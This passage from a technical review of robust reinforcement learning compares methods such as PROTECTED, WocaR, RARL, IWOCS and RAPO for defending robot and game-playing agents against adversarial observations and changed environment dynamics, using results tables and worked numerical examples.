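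In the two-route example, "near" returns 9 without an attacker and −9 under attack, while "far" returns 7.2 and 5.4. A method that optimises only the worst case chooses "far" however rare attacks are, but "near" has the higher average return if attacks occur in fewer than one episode in nine.

The designer may not know how often attacks will occur. The group's method, PROTECTED, therefore keeps several policies and chooses among them after deployment. At the start of each episode the agent draws a policy at random according to a set of weights, and at the end it uses the return to update them. The aim is to keep regret low. Regret is the return lost by not having used the best single policy throughout:

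$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi,\nu^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\big)$$

Here $\pi^t$ and $\nu^t$ are the policies that the agent and the attacker use in episode $t$.

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do this efficiently if the comparison includes every possible policy. In their example, the attacker shows the agent the same meaningless observation at every step, and the agent earns a reward at the end only if it took the right action every time. With two actions and 20 steps, the agent may have to try about a million action sequences.

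If the comparison covers only a fixed set of $K$ policies, a standard algorithm for repeated choices guarantees an average regret of at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and each reward lies between 0 and 1. With five policies, this guarantees that after 800 episodes the average return is within 20 per cent of the maximum possible return of what the best of the five would have earned.

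The set of policies should be small but include a good response to any attacker. A policy is dominated, and can be left out, if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. For example, choosing "near" and "far" equally often averages 8.1 without an attacker and −1.8 under attack, so it dominates a policy that scores 8 and −5 in those cases. Neither "near" nor "far" dominates the other.

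PROTECTED builds its set one policy at a time. It trains each new policy $\pi$ together with an attacker $\nu$ to maximise

$$J(\pi,\nu)-\max_k J(\pi^k,\nu)$$

where $\pi^k$ are the policies already in the set. The attacker is rewarded for finding conditions in which the new policy does much better than any existing one, rather than for making the return as low as possible. Some tasks need an enormous set. Liu and colleagues construct one with just two states and two actions in which a near-optimal set needs at least $2^H$ policies. In practice, they used five.

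### What PROTECTED gained

The worst scores below are the lowest averages under random noise, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO, natural | PROTECTED, natural | WocaR-PPO, worst | PROTECTED, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,390 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

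The higher natural returns on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fit the argument against a single worst-case policy. The large gains in worst score on Walker2d and Ant need another explanation, since the worst case is what WocaR-RL is meant to optimise. (On the other two robots, the differences in worst score are within sampling error.)

Most of PROTECTED's advantage over WocaR-PPO comes from the policies in its set, rather than from its ability to respond to the attacker by selecting among them online. WocaR-PPO commits to a policy in advance, so Liu and colleagues tested the effect of online selection by applying the same method to a set containing an ATLA, a PA-ATLA and a WocaR-PPO agent. Under PA-AD, this set scored 16 per cent more than WocaR-PPO alone on Walker2d but less than 3 per cent more on the other robots.

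The group's explanation is that worst-case training often gets stuck at a poor local solution. Under PA-AD, the best of 21 WocaR-PPO agents scored 3,284 on Hopper and 4,579 on HalfCheetah, slightly more than the best PROTECTED agents. This suggests that WocaR-PPO's objective can produce very robust agents on those robots, but not reliably. PROTECTED's reliability is harder to judge, because this comparison lists its median scores as 4,239 on Walker2d and 4,273 on Ant, while the main results list 5,803 and 4,312. The 4,239 and 4,273 are probably copying errors, because they are identical to the scores of the best WocaR-PPO agents.

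PROTECTED also had a higher average return than the fixed policies on Ant when the PA-AD attacker switched on and off. But the agent selects its policy online, and it needed up to 800 episodes to identify the best one against an unfamiliar attacker. For a robot that takes 20 actions a second, with 1,000 steps per episode, that is about 11 hours under attack. The agent must also observe its rewards after deployment, and its owner must be able to tolerate some bad episodes. Training PROTECTED took about twice as long as training WocaR-PPO.

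The simplest way for a direct worst-case method to respond is to put less weight on the worst case. The WocaR experiments tested this in 2022, and agents with higher natural returns did worse under attack. In the two-route example, no fixed weight gives both a return of 9 without an attacker and a return of 5.4 under attack.

Andam and colleagues, who adjust the weight during training, also consider requiring that no update lower the worst-case return. This constraint could lead to a better compromise, but it would still produce a single policy that cannot respond to how often attacks occur.

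PROTECTED's algorithm could respond to different attacks by choosing among WocaR agents with different weights, and training these agents would require no attacker. The set of existing agents that Liu and colleagues tested contained only one WocaR agent, so their results provide little evidence about this option.

### Image changes outside the norm ball

The attack radius is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Moving a Pong frame sideways by one pixel leaves the game looking almost the same, while deleting the ball removes the information the agent needs most. Both edits have about the same $\ell_\infty$ size, because the norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel and each edit turns some of the ball's pixels from bright to dark. Both lie far outside the usual radius of 1/255 or 3/255.

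Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, studied changes to observations that preserve their meaning, such as small rotations and shifts in brightness. Across a wide range of settings, agents trained to resist attacks within the norm ball were less robust to these changes than ordinary agents.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate realistic false frames that change an image's meaning. One version of the attack edits the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a driving agent's view. The other shows the agent a consistent but imaginary sequence, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

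The group tested its attack against five defences on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. DMBP, the only defence not described so far, uses a diffusion model and past observations to reconstruct the true state. The table covers Doom, AirSim and two of the Atari games. The group averaged returns over ten episodes for each of the attack's two versions, and the table gives the lower average.

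| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | 1.2 | −354 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 19.4 | −375 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | 20.2 | −310 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −21.0 | 10.2 | −336 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −21.0 | 10.6 | −303 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −20.6 | 19.2 | −302 | 6.2 |

In three of these four tasks, no defence kept much of the return. The group writes that its attack cut returns by more than half, but in Freeway WocaR-DQN's score was only 41 per cent below the unattacked DQN's. Even when the attack was limited to a quarter of the steps, chosen using WocaR's own state importance weight, WocaR-DQN lost every point in Pong.

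Some of these defences had looked much safer under conventional attacks. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 29.4 under four norm-ball attacks, including a coupled version of PA-AD, at a radius of 15/255. The diffusion-based attacks reduced its score to 21.8 and 10.6. The group did not test GRAD or PROTECTED, which it considered too computationally demanding to train on images.

Training with a larger radius would not solve this problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can turn every frame the same grey, so an agent trained for that radius would have to act as if it were blind. Removing a bright object from a dark background can require an even larger radius. Much smaller increases reduced CAR-DQN's natural return in RoadRunner, and Schott and colleagues warn that overly strong attacks can stop an agent from learning. The diffusion study tested only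 one version of each defence, so it does not show whether a moderate increase would have helped.

For changes that preserve meaning, it is better to replace the norm ball with a set of realistic edits. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed extending RADIAL to rotations and changes of colour or brightness, but their experiments used norm-ball attacks. WocaR's operator would remain valid for such a set. A set of rotations depends on one number, the angle, whereas a norm ball around an 84 by 84 image has 7,056 dimensions.

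Redefining the set helps much less against attacks that change what an observation means. If a false frame of an empty road is indistinguishable from a real one, an agent that sees only that frame cannot know whether to brake. Tracking past observations helps only if the false frames contradict them, and the imaginary sequences are designed not to. Even one true observation can expose such a sequence, so a separate sensor the attacker cannot reach may protect the agent better than further worst-case training.

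## Worst-case training when the environment's dynamics change

An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the environment. A robot can also fail because the environment differs from the one it trained in, for example when it carries a heavier load or walks on ice. As with false observations, researchers can prepare agents for such changes either by training an opponent that disturbs the environment or by putting the worst case into the Bellman backup, the calculation that turns the next state's value into a target for the current state's value.

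### Robust MDPs

Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out the standard model, the robust MDP, in 2005. The agent sees the true state but does not know the exact transition probabilities. For each state and action, the designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state, usually centred on a nominal model such as a simulator. An adversary then picks the most damaging distribution in the set. The robust Bellman operator is

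$$(\mathcal T_{\mathrm{rob}}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The operator is a contraction, and the policy that acts greedily on its fixed point has the best worst-case value in every state. In state-adversarial MDPs, a single policy that is best in every state may not exist, because the attacker can make different states look alike.

WocaR's reachable action set changes with the policy, whereas the designer of a robust MDP fixes the uncertainty set before training. Suppose that in the two-route example a gust of wind, rather than a false observation, can make the agent go left in N or F. Smoothing the policy could make "near" safe from false observations but not from wind, so "far" remains the better route however the agent trains. The fixed set also simplifies the mathematics, because the robust operator is a contraction even though it picks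 the best action at every step, while WocaR's operator is a contraction only for a fixed policy.

These results depend on rectangularity, the condition that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. In the version used here, the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the transition, as *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) explains. Each backup then has its own minimum.

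Rectangular uncertainty sets model many physical unknowns poorly. Suppose a robot's mass is either low or high. The robot gets a reward of 10 uphill and 4 downhill if its mass is low, and 4 uphill and 10 downhill if its mass is high, so the total is 14 either way. A rectangular set lets the robot be heavy uphill and light downhill, which gives a worst case of 8.

### Robust Q-learning under contamination

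In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou (2021) chose an uncertainty set that makes the minimum easy to compute:

$$\mathcal P(s,a)=\big\{(1-\rho)P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\rho\,q\big\}$$

Here $P$ is the nominal model and $q$ can be any distribution over states. With probability $\rho$, the contamination level, the adversary may send the agent anywhere. The worst destination is always the state with the lowest value, so the training target for a recorded step is

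$$y=r+\gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\rho\min_{x\in S}\max_{a'}Q(x,a')\Big]$$

Wang and Zou write this with costs instead of rewards, which swaps every maximum and minimum. Suppose the reward is zero, the next state is worth 10, the lowest-valued state is worth −10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The ordinary target is 9. A contamination level of 0.1 lowers it to $0.9\times(0.9\times10-0.1\times10)=7.2$.

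The method needs no opponent and no altered simulator. The formula is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate. The agent stores only its table of action values, which has 3,000 entries for a task with 500 states and six actions. A full table of transition probabilities for the same task would have 1.5 million. Wang and Zou prove that the method converges to the optimal robust values and needs as many samples as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor.

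They also prove that the contamination set lies inside a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, which contains every distribution within that distance of the nominal one. The ball is therefore at least as conservative as contamination, although they describe contamination as more conservative. If the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability and the lowest state is worth −10, contamination of 0.1 gives an expected value of 3.5. With a total variation radius of 0.1, an adversary can move 0.1 of the probability from the better state to the lowest one, which gives 3.

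### Contamination and the discount factor

The same simplicity limits what an agent can learn from contamination. The term $\gamma\rho\min_x\max_{a'}Q(x,a')$ is the same for every state and action, so it acts like a constant added to every reward, which does not change the best policy in a task that never ends. The robust policy is therefore the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with the discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$, or 0.81 in the example. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) makes the same link for tasks with a failure state whose value is zero, where the constant disappears. If episodes can end, the constant also penalises or rewards each further step.

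A lower discount factor makes the agent prefer earlier rewards. At 0.9, a reward of 12 after two steps is worth 9.72 and a reward of 10 after one step is worth 9, so the agent prefers the later reward. At 0.81, they are worth 7.87 and 8.1, so it prefers the earlier one.

But contamination does not make the agent avoid particular dangers. In the two-route example, contamination of 0.1 reduces the lead of "near" from 1.8 to 1.62, and no level below 1 reverses it. The assumed shock is equally likely on both routes, so the method cannot represent a hazard that exists only in N unless the designer specifies a higher contamination level there.

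Wang and Zou tested robust Q-learning on CartPole and on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes. They trained agents in a simulator that sometimes moved them to a random state, then tested them without these disturbances. Robust Q-learning earned more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and the gap grew as the disturbance increased. The most informative comparison would be ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor.

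On Taxi, another small grid task, robust Q-learning earned more and varied less during training than a method with a trained opponent that could choose the agent's next state with probability $\rho$. But the test sent agents to the state with the lowest estimated value, which is exactly the disturbance that robust Q-learning assumes.

### An opponent that pushes the robot

The opponent in the Taxi experiment came from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), in which simulated robots trained against a second agent that applied forces to them. This agent could push Hopper's foot in two dimensions, and HalfCheetah's torso and both feet. The two agents took turns learning, an approach ATLA later used too. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a simulator's mass or friction act like extra forces, so an agent that withstands the forces should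 also cope with the errors.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task. The best RARL agent had a natural return of 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for the best ordinary agents. On Hopper and Swimmer, the returns were almost equal. RARL agents also kept more of their return when the robot's mass or the friction of the ground changed.

RARL works on large continuous tasks because it never computes a minimum over transition models. But the opponent needs its own batches of experience, and the simulator must let the opponent apply forces. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces made training unstable, since a strong enough opponent can stop the agent from ever succeeding.

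### Adding worst-case models one at a time

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, replaced the opponent with a series of ordinary training runs. Their method, incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), relies on a property of rectangular robust MDPs:

$$\max_\pi\min_T V_T^\pi(s)=\min_T\max_\pi V_T^\pi(s)$$

where $T$ is a transition model. On the right, the task is to find the model in which even the best agent earns least. For any one model, finding the best agent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. IWOCS repeats four steps:

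1. The trainer trains an agent in one model and keeps its critic.
2. The trainer rates each action by the lowest value that any stored critic gives it. The combined policy takes the action with the highest rating.
3. The trainer searches for the model in which this policy does worst.
4. If the policy's return there matches the prediction, training stops. Otherwise, the trainer returns to the first step with the new model.

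The ratings can be too optimistic because each critic rates actions as if the agent knew which model it was in. Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind the left door in one model and behind the right door in another. Ignoring discounting, both critics give walking to the doors a value of 10, so the minimum is also 10. An agent that always picks the same door gets nothing in one of the models. The search then returns a model already in the collection, and training on it again adds nothing. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that IWOCS may stop early and may not converge to the true robust value.

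The uncertainty set in the two-door example is not rectangular, because the prize's position links what happens at each door. The uncertainty sets in the group's robot benchmarks are not rectangular either, since one mass or friction value applies throughout an episode. The equation that motivates IWOCS is therefore not guaranteed to hold for these benchmarks.

For robots, IWOCS trains each agent with SAC and searches for the worst model with an evolutionary algorithm. It does not use a critic in states that the critic's training data did not cover. If no critic is usable in a state, the agent follows a policy trained by domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physical properties.

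### IWOCS on the robot benchmarks

Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS on 11 tasks in which two or three physical properties could vary. They scaled the worst-case scores so that TD3, an ordinary off-policy algorithm, gets 0 and M2TD3, which trains an opponent to choose the simulator's properties, gets 1. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Task | Varying properties | RARL | Domain randomisation | IWOCS |
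|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | −1.32 | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| Ant | 3 | −1.28 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | −0.05 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | −0.13 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Hopper | 2 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 6.34 |
| Hopper | 3 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 4.64 |
| HumanoidStandup | 2 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| HumanoidStandup | 3 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| InvertedPendulum | 2 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 2.82 |
| Walker | 2 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
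| Walker | 3 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 2.10 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.88 |

A version of IWOCS that searched a grid of models averaged 2.04. Only two or three properties varied, so the group could also measure the worst case with a grid, which is much closer to an exhaustive test than any set of observation attacks.

IWOCS beat M2TD3 on six of the 11 tasks, but its high average comes mainly from the two Hopper tasks, and without them it averages 1.08. Part of the Hopper result comes from SAC, since ordinary SAC agents more than doubled M2TD3's worst-case scores there. IWOCS then more than doubled SAC's scores. RARL's poor results suggest that training against forces does not reliably prepare a robot for large changes in mass and friction, although this version of RARL used DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3.

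The sample comparison also favours IWOCS, because it does not count the test episodes used to find the worst models. Every method had 4 or 5 million environment steps, and IWOCS used all of its steps to train agents. With the published settings, each search for a worst model could take another 6,000 episodes, or up to 6 million steps if every episode lasts 1,000 steps. IWOCS also took roughly twice as long to run as SAC, for example 36 hours instead of 18 on Ant with two varying properties.

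### Why exact backups scale poorly

The three methods make different demands on the designer:

| Method | What the simulator must allow | Extra environment steps | Requirement for the uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Q-learning | Ordinary interaction | None | A simple formula for the minimum |
| RARL | Forces applied from outside | Separate batches for the opponent | A limit on the forces |
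| IWOCS | Changes to mass, friction and similar properties | Test episodes in many models | A few adjustable properties |

An exact robust backup has to solve a minimisation for every state and action. Dividing each of Hopper's 11 sensor readings into ten levels would give 100 billion states. The contamination model reduces the minimisation to a simple formula, but that formula still requires the lowest value over all states. A robot's critic is unreliable in states the robot has never visited, and the state with the lowest estimated value may be physically impossible. Wang and Zou's version for larger tasks replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, but it still sums over every state, and it evaluates a given policy instead of finding a better one.

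Other uncertainty sets avoid the search over all states but need more data. If the set contains every distribution $q$ whose KL divergence from the nominal model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,P)$, is at most $\delta$, the worst expected value is

$$\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big[-\eta\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\,e^{-V(s')/\eta}-\eta\delta\Big]$$

This replaces a search over distributions with a search for one number, $\eta$. But the average in the first term is inside a logarithm, so one observed next state is no longer enough to estimate that term. The term has the same form as VALT's soft worst-case value, which was 2.83 for equally likely values of 10 and 0 at a temperature ($\eta$ here) of 5. Estimates from single next states would each be 10 or 0 and would average 5, the ordinary mean, with no pessimism.

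In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) note that two deep robust methods, RNAC and EWoK, require many samples because they draw several next states for each state and action. To avoid searching for the worst case, their own method trains on dynamics sampled from the uncertainty set and limits the policy's complexity. It outperformed RNAC on MuJoCo robots.

Another option is to learn a model of the environment. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) fit a diffusion model to recorded transitions and use it to generate next states. They prove bounds on the final policy's worst-case return, with separate terms for errors in the model and the critic. The paper has no experiments.

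KL sets have a further problem in deterministic simulators, because they contain only distributions over next states that are possible under the nominal model. A deterministic simulator has only one possible next state for each state and action, so the set contains only the nominal model, and the robust backup is the same as the ordinary one.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) deals with this by combining simulators with different physical properties. Its method, RAPO, adds a KL-based backup to PPO. A small network predicts the temperature in the formula (the paper uses the inverse of $\eta$), and a numerical search adjusts it to the permitted divergence. The trainer also gives more weight to simulators in which the current policy does badly. RAPO needs no opponent acting in the environment, but it needs adjustable simulators and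 several next states for each backup.

RAPO was tested on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. The load and cable were twice the largest sizes used in training, and the disturbances were twice as strong.

| Method | Tracking error, successful flights (cm) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 14.6 | 12% |
| RARL | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 9.4 | 0% |

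The crash rates are less precise than they appear. Kim and Sreenath say they used 20 episodes, which cannot produce the reported rate of 12 per cent. Even a drone that crashes on one flight in ten would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 flights without a crash. On Walker2d, removing either the temperature network or the reweighting of simulators made RAPO less robust, so its results do not come from the backup alone.
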